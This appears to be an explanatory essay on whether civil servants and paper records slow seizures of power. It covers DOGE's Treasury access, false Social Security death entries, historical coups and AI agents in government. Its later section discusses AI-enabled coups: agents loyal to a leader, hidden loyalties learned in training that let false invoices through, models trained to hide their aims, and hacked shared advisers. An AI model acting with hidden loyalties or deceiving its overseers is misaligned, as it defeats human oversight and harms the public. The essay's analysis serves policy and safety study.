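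David Lebryk, the Treasury's most senior career official, had worked there for decades, and Trump had just made him acting secretary. He clashed with Musk's allies over access to the payment systems, according to a Washington Post report reprinted in the Daily Herald as *Senior U.S. official to exit after rift with Musk allies*. He announced his retirement on 31 January. According to GAO, the bureau granted Elez access to both payment programs that day. Two weeks later, Krause took over the duties of the fiscal assistant secretary, who oversees the bureau. CBPP, a think tank critical of the administration, notes that no political official had held this responsibility in decades.

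Nineteen states sued on 7 February because they feared that DOGE would expose their bank details and might block money they were owed. The next day a judge restricted access to the payment data to vetted career staff who needed it for their work, which shut out political appointees. Senate-confirmed Treasury officials regained access three days later.

On 21 February Vargas issued an injunction that kept the DOGE team out of systems containing personal or confidential financial data. The states had also asked her to stop the team from developing ways to halt payments, but she allowed that work to continue because the harm they had asked her to prevent was the disclosure of their bank information.

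In April and May 2025 the court let DOGE members back in if they completed training and vetting and followed safeguards, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of New York v. Trump*. The government appealed that summer. By March 2026 DOGE had disbanded, and the states argued in their *Brief for state appellees* (2026) that the appeal was moot.

The case ended in September 2026. A judge dismissed it because the program was over and the states lacked evidence that the government had withheld payments, according to *One of the Original DOGE Court Battles Just Ended* (Moore, 2026), an article on the conservative site RedState. The case probably ended without a final ruling on whether the original access was lawful.

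### A digital coup or a review of payments

Some critics called these events a digital coup. They could point out that Musk had publicly said he intended to stop certain payments, that the official who resisted was gone within two weeks of the inauguration, and that a political appointee then took over the systems. They also saw the missing safeguards as evidence. John Davisson of EPIC, a privacy group, said in *GAO report on DOGE payments access 'just the tip of the iceberg'* (2026) that the Treasury had "flouted basic security safeguards".

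The administration answered that lawfully appointed employees were reviewing how the government pays its bills. The Treasury compared their access to an auditor's and said that the agency making a payment is always in charge of the process. Krause could also cite years of GAO reports urging the government to get better at detecting fraudulent payments.

Trump had won an election and already held executive power, so "coup" is strictly the wrong word. The more serious charge is that he used that power to withhold money Congress had voted to spend, which would mean a sitting leader exceeded his authority. The evidence for this from inside the payment systems is limited to one held file, some reported requests that officials turned down, and a process that could have held many more files.

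The team relied mostly on authority from an elected president. Elez didn't break into anything. The Treasury Secretary approved the plan, the bureau gave him a laptop and walked him through the systems, and its staff searched the landing zone on the team's behalf. The request that the bureau not process a payment came from another government department, the State Department. After Lebryk left, the administration could choose who would oversee the bureau.

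An outside intruder would have to steal or fake each of these things. An intruder who had obtained the same right, granted by mistake, to change payment amounts might have diverted some money. But once the bureau noticed, it would have called the police, corrected the files and closed his account, and he couldn't have replaced the official who closed it.

The court also limited the DOGE team's authority. A day after the states sued, it barred the team from the payment data for two months. The administration fought the order in court instead of ignoring it. A usurper who controlled the police might have told the bureau to disregard the judge, and the bureau's staff would then have had to decide whom to obey.

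### Entering living people as dead

Two months after the Treasury dispute began, the Social Security Administration altered a register to put pressure on the people listed in it. Americans use their Social Security numbers to work, pay tax and open bank accounts. When someone dies, the agency records the death in its Death Master File, and banks and government agencies use the data to stop doing business in that person's name.

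In April 2025 the Social Security Administration recorded 6,231 living immigrants as dead. The agency told its inspector general that its acting commissioner, Leland Dudek, had instructed it to do so after the Department of Homeland Security supplied the names, according to a letter from SSA OIG (2025). The immigrants had come to the United States under a temporary status called parole. A White House official said that they were on the FBI's terrorist watch list or had FBI criminal records, according to Axios' *Social Security is now an immigration enforcement tool* (2025).

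Homeland Security told the agency that the immigrants' parole had ended and that they were no longer in the country lawfully, but an Associated Press explainer in the Jamaica Gleaner (2025) said they were there legally. It also quoted the White House, which said it wanted to remove the "monetary incentive" to stay so that people would deport themselves. Advocates for immigrants called the policy "digital murder".

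A living person with a death entry can't legally get a job or collect benefits, and may lose access to a bank account. CBS News' *Trump administration invalidates Social Security numbers of immigrants* called this equivalent to a "financial death". Banks routinely check the agency's data and act on it, and they normally have no reason to doubt a death entry, so the agency didn't have to persuade any bank to punish anyone.

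The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Social Security Administration misclassifies certain immigrants as dead* collects reports of what happened next. A senior executive at the agency objected and lost his job, according to the Washington Post. By 18 April nearly three dozen immigrants, about 0.6% of those on the list, had gone to Social Security offices, proved that they were alive and had their entries corrected. The rest may not have known they were on the list, or may have been afraid to go to a government office.

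In early June the agency stopped listing the whole group as dead. Later that month it marked their records to show that they had no current immigration status. The New York Times reported that the system banks use to check Social Security numbers now showed these people as "unverified". Removing the false death listings may therefore not have fully undone their effect on these people's bank accounts. The inspector general decided not to investigate further.

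The list might have become much longer. In June 2026 Jeremiah Schofield, a former executive at the agency, alleged that Homeland Security had sent a second list in late April 2025, with 2.7 million names to mark as dead. He checked a sample and found that everyone in it was alive. Some were US citizens, and one was a widow living on survivor benefits. Schofield says he refused to help after the agency's lawyers warned that the plan could break federal law, according to another Washington Post report in the Daily Herald.

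According to the Office of Senator Blumenthal's *Blumenthal and Warren demand information on alarming whistleblower disclosure*, a DOGE staffer allegedly told Schofield's superior that the false entries were meant to ruin these people's lives so that they would leave the country, or to make them seek help at a Social Security office, where staff would send them on to be detained. If the account is accurate, the planners expected to use office visits, which had let a few dozen people correct their entries in April, to detain people. The Miami Herald reports that the agency denied having planned to classify 2.7 million people as dead. Schofield says that, to his knowledge, it had not marked them as dead by the time he left in October 2025.

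Large changes to the same records can also be legitimate. In October 2026 the agency announced that it had added 17 million missing dates of death, according to *Social Security Administration Corrects Nearly 15% of Active Social Security Numbers* (2026). Nothing suggests that it used the update to hide false entries. But 6,231 names would have made up less than 0.04% of the update, so somebody checking only the totals would not have noticed them.

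An intruder could in principle have added the same 6,231 names, but the agency would have restored the old records as soon as it found out. In 2025 the agency knew from the start that the people it had listed were alive, and the entries stayed for about two months because its own leadership had ordered them.

### Stealing a company through the register

People without any political authority can also get others to obey a false entry, though on a small scale. In a practice known as raiding, criminals in Russia and Ukraine have taken over companies, farmland and buildings by using forged papers, bribes or both to get a registrar or notary to record a new owner or director. The new "director" can then show an official extract to the company's bank and guards and to the police, who may help him against the real owner.

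In the best-known case, Russian police searched the Moscow offices of the investment fund Hermitage Capital and its lawyers in 2007 and took the seals and founding documents of three of the fund's companies. People with no right to the companies then registered them under a new owner. The new management claimed back about $230 million in tax that the companies had paid, and officials approved the refund within a day. Changing the register entry allowed the thieves to collect the money from the tax authority, although they also needed help from corrupt officials.

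A court can reverse such an entry. The real owner first asks the court to freeze the record so that nobody can resell the property. She then must show that the signature or decision behind the entry was false. If she succeeds, the court cancels the entry and the registrar restores her name. Ukraine's justice ministry can also cancel a registrar's decision after a complaint, which is usually faster than a trial. In both countries, an owner who lost property against her will can generally reclaim it, even from a buyer who didn't know about the fraud.

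This works much better for land than for money, which can be moved abroad within hours. It also takes months or years and requires a judge willing to rule against the new owner. A usurper who registered the main television company in a friend's name on the night of a coup would need the entry to stand for only a few days.

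## Whether civil servants and paper records slow a seizure

Before the friend could own the television company, a registrar would have to record him as its owner, and the registrar might refuse. Defenders of paper government argue that it is harder to seize because each of a usurper's orders passes through many people like the registrar, who can delay it, leak it or decline to carry it out.

Suppose a usurper wants to stop paying pensions in a rebellious city, and the pension office works on paper. His minister signs a letter, a department head turns it into instructions, clerks in the city's branches pull the files, and cashiers turn people away. A clerk who dislikes the order can query the wording, delay the letter for a week or phone a newspaper. If the order needs 50 people and each independently has a 5% chance of refusing, the chance that all 50 comply is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. If a single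 administrator with the same chance of refusing can stop the payments from a keyboard, the chance of compliance is 95%.

The calculation makes paper look safer than it is. One refusal rarely stops an order, because a manager can give the file to somebody else. Officials also don't decide independently. They watch their colleagues, as the army officers Singh interviewed did, so they may all refuse or all comply.

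### Weber's case that officials will comply

The German sociologist Max Weber thought that officials would usually comply. In *Economy and Society* (English translation 1968), he describes the official as a small cog with one specialized task, who normally can't start or stop the mechanism himself. He is loyal to his office, not to a person, and he needs the salary. Both the public and an invading army need his work. A bureaucracy is therefore "easily made to work for anybody who knows how to gain control over it", and an occupier only has to replace the top officials. Weber adds that Bismarck, who had made his ministers completely dependent on him, was surprised to see them carry on calmly after he resigned.

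Weber thought coups were replacing revolutions for this reason. He also thought files mattered less than habits. Some anarchists hoped to end domination by destroying public documents, but Weber called this naive because people would keep following the rules they were used to.

But Weber also describes officials who didn't comply. When Frederick the Great of Prussia issued angry decrees to abolish serfdom, his officials ignored them as the passing ideas of a dilettante. Weber says a ruler depends on his officials' expertise but can replace uncooperative ones as long as others are waiting for promotion. He adds that only officials with money of their own can risk losing their jobs. On this account, refusal should work best when officials can live without their salaries and the usurper has nobody to replace them.

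### Berlin, 1920

In early 1920 the German government began dissolving the Freikorps, armed groups of former soldiers. One of them, the Ehrhardt Brigade, marched on Berlin rather than disband, and the regular army refused to fire on men it considered comrades. Deutschlandmuseum's *Government forced to flee Berlin* recounts that the ministers called on trade unions and government officials to organize a general strike, then fled to Stuttgart. On 13 March Wolfgang Kapp, who ran East Prussia's agricultural credit banks, declared himself chancellor.

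The strike began on 15 March, stopping traffic and cutting off Berlin's electricity, gas and water. Ministry officials stayed loyal to the elected government, and the Reichsbank, the central bank, refused to pay Kapp's people, according to German History in Documents and Images' *The Kapp-Lüttwitz Putsch*. Kapp gave up on 17 March, four days after declaring himself chancellor.

The strike and the officials' refusal happened in the same few days, so nobody can tell whether the officials would have defeated Kapp without the strike. It also helped them that the lawful government was still free and telling them to refuse, and that Kapp had no time to find replacements or wait for their savings to run out. Even so, the case is hard to reconcile with Weber's view. Kapp had run a large public institution and presumably knew how an administration worked, but the officials still refused to work for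 him.

### Petrograd, 1917

After the Bolsheviks seized power in Petrograd, then Russia's capital, on 7 November 1917 by the modern calendar, tens of thousands of officials went on strike. The historian Anne O'Donnell writes in *The Bolsheviks Versus the Deep State* (2017) that many took keys, files, account numbers and code books home. According to *Strike of State Employees* (1917), a report in the newspaper Delo Naroda, staff at the Foreign Ministry laughed when Leon Trotsky introduced himself as the new minister, and they went home when he told them to go back to work.

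Obolenskii-Osinskii (1918), in *How We Got Control of the State Bank*, describes how he and other Bolsheviks got the money their new government needed. They first demanded ten million rubles, but the staff answered that the bank's rules required an order from the Treasury. Soldiers and sailors then marched on the bank with a band. This alarmed the guards and junior employees, who had supported the Bolsheviks, and the troops withdrew.

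Next, the government dismissed the bank's manager and gave Obolenskii-Osinskii his job. Almost all the senior staff stopped work. Some of the new managers knew banking theory, but none knew this bank's procedures, or even how many vaults it had. They borrowed bookkeepers from workers' organizations and insurance boards. Sailors brought in the three men who kept the keys and seals of the main cash office, and the men handed over the keys when the Bolsheviks threatened to arrest them.

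Even with the keys, the new managers waited three more days because they feared that simply taking the money would offend the remaining accountants and make them strike too. When they took five million rubles, they persuaded a cashier to enter the sum in the ledger. The withdrawal came less than a week after they had dismissed the manager and a little over three weeks after the revolution.

Other officials held out for a month or two, and the finance ministry's bankers until mid-March. The American journalist John Reed writes in an eyewitness account on the Marxists Internet Archive that threats to their jobs and pensions did not bring them back. Poverty was more effective, as the strike funds ran out and the Bolsheviks abolished so much private business that one striker saw "no field of action for me except in the service of the state". This fits Weber's remark about officials without money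 of their own.

O'Donnell argues that the strike helped the Bolsheviks in the end. They created the Cheka, their secret police, expressly to break the strike, and they built new institutions alongside the old ones. They could tolerate the chaos because they wanted to destroy the old state anyway. A usurper who wanted to take over a working economy might have given in sooner.

### Myanmar since 2021

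In February 2021 Myanmar's army overthrew the elected government. Health workers walked out of public hospitals, and railway workers, teachers and bank staff soon joined them, as AP's *100 days in power, Myanmar junta holds pretense of control* (2021) describes. At the peak, nearly half of the country's one million civil servants were on strike, according to the Independent Research Network's *Myanmar's Civil Disobedience Movement* (2022). Mizzima, a Myanmar news outlet, reported that the junta admitted to about 30%.

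The army dismissed more than 130,000 teachers, over a third of the total. By August 2022 it had arrested around 600 health workers and more than 200 teachers. Strikers also lost their public housing, according to *Myanmar* (Diamond 2021), a report for the German broadcaster DW. The Independent Research Network cites an estimate that more than 150,000 strikers had returned to work by late 2022, while an official of the opposition's shadow government said that about 350,000 were still registered with it. Few senior officials had ever joined the strike, which many of the junior strikers resented, so the army still had people who knew how to run the ministries.

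It also had an army that was willing to kill strikers, and relatively few soldiers defected. Kapp had a brigade and the support of some generals, but the army merely declined to stop him.

Arab News reported that early in 2026, after an election in which a fifth of the townships did not vote, Myanmar's junta asked former civil servants to report back and offered to take them off its blacklists. The junta evidently still needed them. Several hundred thousand people had refused to work for its leader, Min Aung Hlaing. This badly damaged his administration but did not remove him, and in October he appointed a new defence minister (DVB, *Min Aung Hlaing appoints Yar Pyae as new Defence Minister*, 2026).

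### Paper registers in the service of an occupier

Before the Second World War, the Netherlands built a paper population register meant to follow everyone "from cradle to grave". *The Dark Side of Numbers* (Seltzer and Anderson, 2001) reports that by early 1941, under German occupation, the head of the registration office, J. L. Lentz, had adapted it to create special registers of Jews and Roma.

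That January the occupiers ordered everyone with at least one Jewish grandparent to register. *The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival* (Croes, 2006) reports that 160,820 people registered and that hardly anyone is known to have refused. Lentz's office turned the forms into a card index. Because the work was done on paper, it took months even with 25 extra typists, which was too slow for the German security police. They told the municipalities, province by province, to hand over lists of their Jewish residents. The municipalities cooperated, so the police did not have to wait for the index.

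Jewish people's identity cards carried a "J", so any policeman could identify the holders in the street, according to Lernen aus der Geschichte, a German history-teaching site. The occupiers deported 107,000 people, about 102,000 of whom were murdered.

According to Croes, 27% of Jews in the Netherlands survived the Holocaust, compared with 60% in Belgium and 75% in France. The historian Johan Blom thinks the main reason for the low Dutch rate is that the bureaucracy was so efficient, with almost complete registration and identity cards that were hard to forge. Croes objects that the whole country registered Jews in the same way, yet survival ranged from 20% in the province of Drenthe to 56% in Zeeland. He concludes that registration could make persecution easier but did not ensure its success. That conclusion is convincing, but a comparison within the Netherlands can't measure the effect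 of a system the whole country shared, so registration may still have lowered survival everywhere.

Seltzer and Anderson report that foreign Jewish refugees in the Netherlands died at a lower rate than Dutch Jews, and think the best explanation is that the refugees avoided registration. Croes, using later data, found no national difference in survival between Dutch and German Jews, which weakens this argument.

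The historians Griffioen and Zeller, in *The Netherlands*, put more weight on the police and on the chances of hiding. The German police had sole control of deportations from the Netherlands. They calmed people with tens of thousands of temporary exemptions, which they later withdrew. Dutch networks for hiding people formed late. In France, ordinary French police arrested two-thirds of the people deported. But from October 1942, after protests by the church, the French government, which had been collaborating, refused to continue with mass arrests. Its paperwork was no harder to use than before.

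Accounts differ on whether René Carmille, France's statistics chief under the German occupation, protected people or endangered them. He offered to process the census of Jews on punch cards, and received 140,000 forms from 1942. Timandra Harkness (2025), in an extract from *Technology is Not the Problem*, presents him as a member of the Resistance who never produced the single register the Germans wanted. Some say he altered the machines so they couldn't punch the column identifying Jews. The Gestapo arrested him in 1944, and he died in Dachau. Seltzer and Anderson instead count him among the officials who used the occupation to promote new data collection that put people at further risk. Both accounts may be partly right, since he could have proposed a dangerous register and later avoided finishing it.

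### The records the Taliban inherited

In August 2021 the Taliban took over Afghanistan, along with identity and payroll systems that foreign governments had helped build. The systems hold iris scans, fingerprints, photographs, jobs, home addresses and relatives' names, according to Human Rights Watch's *New Evidence that Biometric Data Systems Imperil Afghans*. The organization thought the Taliban might already have used the data against opponents in some cases.

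A former military commander said the Taliban took his fingerprints to find out whether he had been in the army and threatened to kill him if he had, according to Inverse's *The Taliban uses leftover U.S. biometric data to monitor Afghans*. They found no match, and he didn't know why. Another man, Rafiee, had protected himself earlier by not applying for the electronic identity card because he feared the data would fall into the wrong hands, Context's *A year on, Afghans hide out fearing death by data* reports.

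These are individual testimonies, and they don't establish how much of the data the Taliban could search. Biometric Update's *Evidence of Taliban attempting biometric searches leaves data access unclear* recounts another, from a source who told Human Rights Watch that the Taliban had detained several former employees of a company that managed one of the systems and tried to make them help run it, but the employees declined. If this account is accurate, the Taliban had the same problem as the Bolsheviks, who held the State Bank's building but lacked the people who knew how the bank worked.

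A working database is still more dangerous than a card index because it is faster. It could produce in seconds a list that took Lentz's typists months. Months can be long enough for people to hide or leave the country, if they realize what the list is for. A fingerprint can also identify a person who has thrown away his papers.

### What paper adds to refusal

Civil servants and other people did the resisting in Berlin, Petrograd and Myanmar, and paper records helped them a little. Because records were on paper, the Petrograd officials could walk out with the files, and the bank's procedures were mostly in its employees' heads. But paper didn't make anybody refuse to cooperate. The Dutch municipalities had plenty of paper records and still cooperated.

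Digitization can make civil servants' refusal to cooperate less effective by reducing the number of people a usurper needs. If the staff of Estonia's Social Insurance Board went on strike, its software could still pay many families. The strike would put less pressure on a usurper, although families would also suffer less. A strike by nurses or train drivers would be as disruptive as it was before digitization.

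The few people who run the software also become harder to replace. The Bolsheviks could borrow bookkeepers from an insurance board, but a usurper might not find many engineers who understood a national data exchange layer. Ten administrators who together refused to cooperate could hinder him more than a thousand clerks could. But he would have only ten people to arrest, bribe or frighten, and he might later try to replace them with AI.

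A state can deliberately restore some of its officials' ability to refuse orders. For example, its pension system could reject any order to stop more than 100 pensions in a day unless officials at three separate agencies approved it. The choice of officials would matter more than the number. If each had a 5% chance of refusing, they would block an unlawful order only about 14% of the time (1 − 0.95³). If each had a 50% chance, perhaps because one was a judge and another answered to the parliamentary opposition, they would block it 87.5% of the time.

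The three men with the keys in Petrograd show how such a rule can fail. The Bolsheviks could find them all in one city and threaten them with arrest. Officials in different cities, under different employers, would be harder to round up. The law would also have to prevent a leader from quickly replacing them, since the Treasury official who resisted in 2025 was gone within days. The software would have to prevent any single administrator from deleting the rule, or a usurper would need to control only that person.

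### Comparing countries, and the case for going slowly

Singh's list of coup attempts covers many countries rather than a few famous cases, but it ends in 2000, a year before Estonia launched X-Road, so it can't be used to isolate the effect of digitization.

A newer list would not solve the problem by itself. If highly digitized states turned out to have fewer coups, wealth, democracy or stability could explain it. Rich democracies can afford good databases, and they rarely have coups, for reasons that have little to do with databases. Stable governments are also more likely to finish a twenty-year project. Comparing only rich democracies would remove much of this confusion, but it would leave hardly any coups to study. Poor autocracies have more coups, but few of them are highly digitized.

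Researchers could design a better test by comparing places within one country, as Croes did. After a coup in a partly digitized country, they could check whether offices that paid people automatically were more likely to keep working for the plotters than offices that paid by hand. They would still have to account for governments tending to digitize their best-run offices first.

Switzerland digitized slowly, and its doctors were still faxing reports to the health office at the start of the pandemic. Christian Ulbrich of the University of Basel argues in Swissinfo's *Why a slow-paced digital transition may be best for democracy* that a slow, decentralized approach can protect democracy, including from populists who win power and regard the democratic system as an enemy. His team compared Switzerland, Germany, Britain and Estonia, praised Switzerland for spreading data among its municipalities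 and cantons, and thought that courts were safer if they hosted their own data.

The team nevertheless gave Estonia the best rating of the four, though it warned that somebody could turn the country's system against citizens "with minimal intervention". Ulbrich goes too far in saying that anyone who controls both X-Road's operators and its trust services "controls the whole system". Such a person could cut off agencies or impersonate them, but each agency would still keep its own records and could compare them with what the impostor had sent.

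Ulbrich himself accepts that a state has to digitize if the rest of the world does, or be left behind. Mihkel Solvak, a political scientist at the University of Tartu, suggests two changes that don't require a country to digitize slowly. He would involve more people in checking the systems, for instance by having groups with different political views verify the results of online votes. He would also expand the tool that lets Estonians see which agencies have looked at their data.

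The Swiss argument is stronger on decentralization than on the speed of digitization, because a country can digitize quickly and still leave its records with many separate bodies. But separate bodies protect people only if some of them refuse to hand over their records. In 1941 the Dutch municipalities each kept their own population records on paper, and they gave the German police lists when asked.

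## What changes when AI systems carry out government work

A clerk can refuse to hand over a list only if someone has to ask a clerk for it. By the end of the twentieth century, some large Dutch agencies rarely needed to ask one. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how software took over decisions at two of them, one that paid student grants and one that collected traffic fines. Neither agency used AI agents, but the cases help explain which officials ordinary software could replace and which it couldn't.

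### From the counter to the software designer

Dutch student grants used to depend on what individual officials thought of the applicant. Officials estimated the income of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and sometimes phoned students to ask how they were doing. A girl might get less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One department head saw a student arrive by car and decided that anybody with a car could pay for his own education. Bovens and Zouridis call this a street-level bureaucracy, in which the officials who meet the public have a lot of freedom in how they treat each person.

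The agency brought in computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store data and print decisions. To automate one step, it had to standardize the step before, so officials gradually lost freedom to decide cases themselves. By the early 1980s, officials were still formally responsible for each grant, but they pressed a button to accept what the computer proposed. After a new law in 1986, staff only typed in application forms, and no official considered a student's case unless the student objected. Ten years later, these typing jobs were disappearing too, because students entered their own data and other agencies' computers supplied the rest.

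Someone still had to interpret the law, and that power passed to the system designers, who turned its vague terms into code. For student grants, they built in an interpretation of the travel-expenses rules that an administrative court rejected. A misreading in the code affects every student in the country, not only the cases one official handles.

The change had benefits. Software couldn't treat people worse because of the car they drove, and Bovens and Zouridis cite research that found decisions were legally sounder when expert systems fully supported them. It also had drawbacks. A public prosecutor could once reduce a speeding fine if the driver proved that a traffic sign was missing. Under the automated system introduced in 1990, the fine was the same whatever the circumstances.

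Ordinary software works best with laws that have an if/then structure. If a law requires officials to weigh competing interests, programmers have no simple rule to code. Bovens and Zouridis therefore limited their argument to large agencies that process thousands of routine legal cases, and left open whether teaching, nursing or policing would change in the same way.

AI agents can do some of the work that needs judgment. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) defines them as systems that can perform computer-based tasks as competently as human experts. Such an agent could read a disabled man's letter, compare it with his doctor's report, decide whether his need is "serious" and write him an explanation. It couldn't do physical work, such as bathing him or making an arrest, but it could replace many of the desk officials whom fixed software had left in place. These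 officials have the most freedom to delay or soften an order, so a usurper gains more from replacing them than from replacing typists.

### The United Arab Emirates' two-year target

In April 2026 the Cabinet of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced that it would bring AI agents into half of the federal government's sectors and services within two years. Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the prime minister, called AI an "executive government partner", according to HiDubai Focus' *UAE Cabinet Announces Plan to Deploy Agentic AI*. In May the Cabinet told each ministry and federal body to set up a team to carry out the change, headed by its own minister or chief. The same teams set the targets and choose how to measure success, according to Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*.

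On 25 November the Cabinet approved a full strategy and a platform called FedAI. *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government* (Faisal, 2026) describes FedAI as a shared platform on which ministries can build and run agents without each setting up its own system. On 27 November the government announced the first 17 partner companies (Gokulan, 2026, *UAE's next AI leap*). They include Microsoft, IBM, Oracle, Google Cloud and the local company Arabic.AI (Faisal, 2026). The government had not published the full list by 29 November (CairoScene, 2026, *UAE Government Announces 17 Partners for Federal Agentic AI Platform*).

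The announced safeguards mostly concern where the agents run. The strategy requires at least 90% of the government's agent systems to run on secure government infrastructure. The government also promises approved guidelines and clear procedures for adopting AI assistants. A senior official described the approach as "Human leads, AI enables", according to ANI's *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026).

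Government-run infrastructure makes it harder for a foreign company or a hacker to interfere, but it gives little protection against the government itself. The minister in charge of the project, Mohammad Al Gergawi, compared an agent to an extra team member who carries out tasks "exactly the way you want them done", according to Aletihad's *UAE leadership's vision positions country as world's leading government in Agentic AI* (2026). Neither Aletihad nor Gokulan mentions what an agent should do with an unlawful instruction. The plan covers finance, procurement and internal audit, so agents may check spending that other agents approved.

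By late 2026 the government had announced many more targets than results.

| | Target | Reported by the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Use of agents | Half of federal sectors, services and operations within two years | About 140 assistants at one ministry in May |
| Staff | Train 80,000 people to do the work of 800,000 | Training has begun, and nine companies have joined the programme |
| Platform | At least 90% of agent systems on secure government infrastructure | FedAI approved, with 17 partners |
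| Public assistant | "Mira", available from March 2027 | Cabinet approval |

The project's first phase was for training, surveying the government's services and setting priorities. Aletihad's *Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development reviews Second Phase* (2026) reports that ministries' own projects were to start in the next phase. Middle East AI News reports that the government unveiled four working agents in May and gave 50 federal bodies 90 days from June to build their own. None of these reports gives the number of decisions agents now make, or how many of them an official reviews.

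Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires government departments to assess how an automated system might affect people's rights before they use it, according to *The Algorithmic State Architecture (ASA)* (Engin, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2025). Because the directive is the government's instruction to its own departments, a later government could weaken it without asking parliament. The Dutch students had an outside check, since the court that rejected the travel-expenses rule did not answer to the agency. Both protections date from before governments had AI agents, and it is unknown how well they would work if agents made half of a government's decisions.

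### Three risk factors inside a ministry

In their Forethought paper on AI-enabled coups, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar discuss three risk factors, mostly as they apply to AI companies and armies. All three also apply to civil administration.

**AI loyal to a leader.** An AI system is loyal to a leader if it puts that person's orders above the law and the institution it works for. The paper describes a hypothetical popular president who introduces agents throughout the executive, tells them to put his directives first and allows only minimal checks on whether those directives are legal. Officials resign in protest, but he goes ahead. The paper describes this kind of loyalty as especially dangerous in bodies that are supposed to restrain the leader, such as an electoral commission.

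Loyal agents would also let him use powers that the state has but lacks the staff to exercise. Suppose the tax office can audit only 2% of companies a year. With enough agents, he could have it audit every company that donates to the opposition, and each audit might be legal.

**Hidden loyalties.** An agent could appear to serve the ministry while secretly working for someone else, such as an executive at the company that built it or a foreign government. A payments agent might handle a million invoices correctly and let one firm's false invoices through. This resembles the altered software updates that SolarWinds' customers installed, but investigators might find no malicious code to remove, because the model would have learned the loyalty in training. Researchers have already trained AI systems to hide their aims. Davidson and his colleagues thought in April 2025 that such deception was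 still basic and easy to detect, but expected this to change.

**Exclusive access.** A few people could have much more capable AI than anyone who is supposed to check them. If the president's office could produce 300 pages of legal argument for a decree overnight, a court with three clerks would struggle to respond. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect AI companies to use their most advanced systems internally first, and worry that somebody could build up power this way without outsiders noticing.

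It is also dangerous for officials to rely on the same AI adviser. In one Forethought scenario, most officers use the same one, and plotters hack it to tell them all that the coup already has broad support. Civil servants might likewise ask a shared assistant whether an order is lawful and whether other departments are following it. A hacked assistant would be a weaker tool than Singh's radio station, because each official would see only his own answer and couldn't be sure what the others were told. But it could give each official a different argument, chosen to persuade him.

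The paper says that all three factors depend on AI much more advanced than what existed in early 2025. That seems right for robot soldiers and undetectable loyalties. In a benefits office, though, a leader needs only agents that can handle ordinary cases and follow his orders. Civil administration may therefore become vulnerable well before the army does.

### One sentence and 200,000 decisions

Suppose 4,000 caseworkers decide 200,000 applications a month for hardship payments, under a law that offers help to people in "serious need". The government wants to punish a rebellious city, where 12,000 of the applicants live, so a minister sends the caseworkers a letter telling them to be stricter with people from there. If each caseworker independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of giving the letter to a journalist, the chance that at least one leaks it is 1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰⁰, or about 98%. Others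 might quietly ignore the letter.

Now suppose that AI agents decide the applications, using one page of shared instructions that five people maintain. One of the five adds a sentence telling the agents that applicants from this city often exaggerate and should provide independent proof of need. The agents apply it to the next application they read. If the city's approval rate falls from 70% to 40%, another 3,600 people a month go without help. If each of the five has the same one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the change, the chance that at least one does is about 0.5%. Even if each had a 5% chance, the total would be only about 23%.

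Fixed software would make this harder to disguise. A programmer can't easily write a rule for detecting exaggeration, and a line of code that rejects people because of their address would be damaging evidence in court. But the sentence in the instructions sounds like ordinary fraud prevention, and its effect depends on how the agents interpret it, so even an honest official who reads it can't tell how many people will lose their money.

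The victims could still work out what had happened. The agency would now be refusing 60% of the city's applicants instead of 30%, and a local charity might notice the increase. But every refusal letter would give plausible reasons specific to the applicant, and proving a policy existed would require statistics that the agency holds.

### Agents that refuse unlawful orders

Officials have sometimes slowed a seizure of power by refusing to cooperate, and developers could try to train AI agents to refuse too. O'Keefe and his co-authors warn in *Law-Following AI* that AI agents working for governments without this training may be much more willing than human employees to follow unlawful orders. They call such agents "AI henchmen". In a Lawfare article, they propose that governments use AI agents for high-stakes work only if developers have trained them to refuse to break a core set of laws, including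 constitutional and criminal law.

The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* gives practical reasons for choosing law over morality as the standard for AI systems. Laws come from a short list of recognized sources and tend to be more precise than moral rules, and courts can settle disagreements about them.

An AI agent that follows the law would have some advantages over a human official when ordered to break it. The agent has no salary to lose or family to threaten, and if one copy refuses an order, the other copies probably will too. It might have refused to list living immigrants as dead in US Social Security records, and removing it would not have made the other copies more likely to comply.

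The training may not work reliably, however. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) objects that programmers can't code lawful behaviour into these systems the way they can make ordinary software reject an invalid date, because what the systems learn in training doesn't reduce to fixed rules. The law can also be unclear when it matters most, such as in a constitutional crisis where a president and a court each insist that the other is acting illegally.

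The law sometimes requires officials to obey unlawful orders. For example, a law-following AI agent running Estonia's population register would have to carry out an unlawful instruction once the ministry repeated it in writing. A leader with a majority in parliament could also change the law before giving the order.

A leader who controls procurement has the simpler option of buying agents that don't refuse. Some engineers once predicted that society would reject autonomous agents until somebody could credibly make them safe, but *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) observes that this has not happened. Davidson and his colleagues are a little more hopeful, pointing out that a government can't rewrite a supplier's terms of service on its own, and that many would-be usurpers are opportunists who won't try if the opportunity never arises. Agents that refuse would probably stop an official with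 a stolen login, but they would do much less to stop a president who has four years to replace them.

### Fuller logs, and who can read them

An AI agent can leave a much fuller record than a clerk, whose reasons mostly go unrecorded. The system can store every document the agent opened, its exact instructions at the time and its written reasoning, although that reasoning may not always match what determined the decision. The Forethought paper recommends reviewing these logs both in real time and afterwards, because some misuse becomes visible only over many sessions.

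Auditors can also test agents in a way that they can't test clerks, because clerks can't redo last month's decisions in the same frame of mind. Auditors could take 1,000 old applications from the rebellious city, change only the address, and have the agents decide them again. If the results improve when the applicants seem to live elsewhere, the auditors have found the effect of the added sentence, perhaps within an hour.

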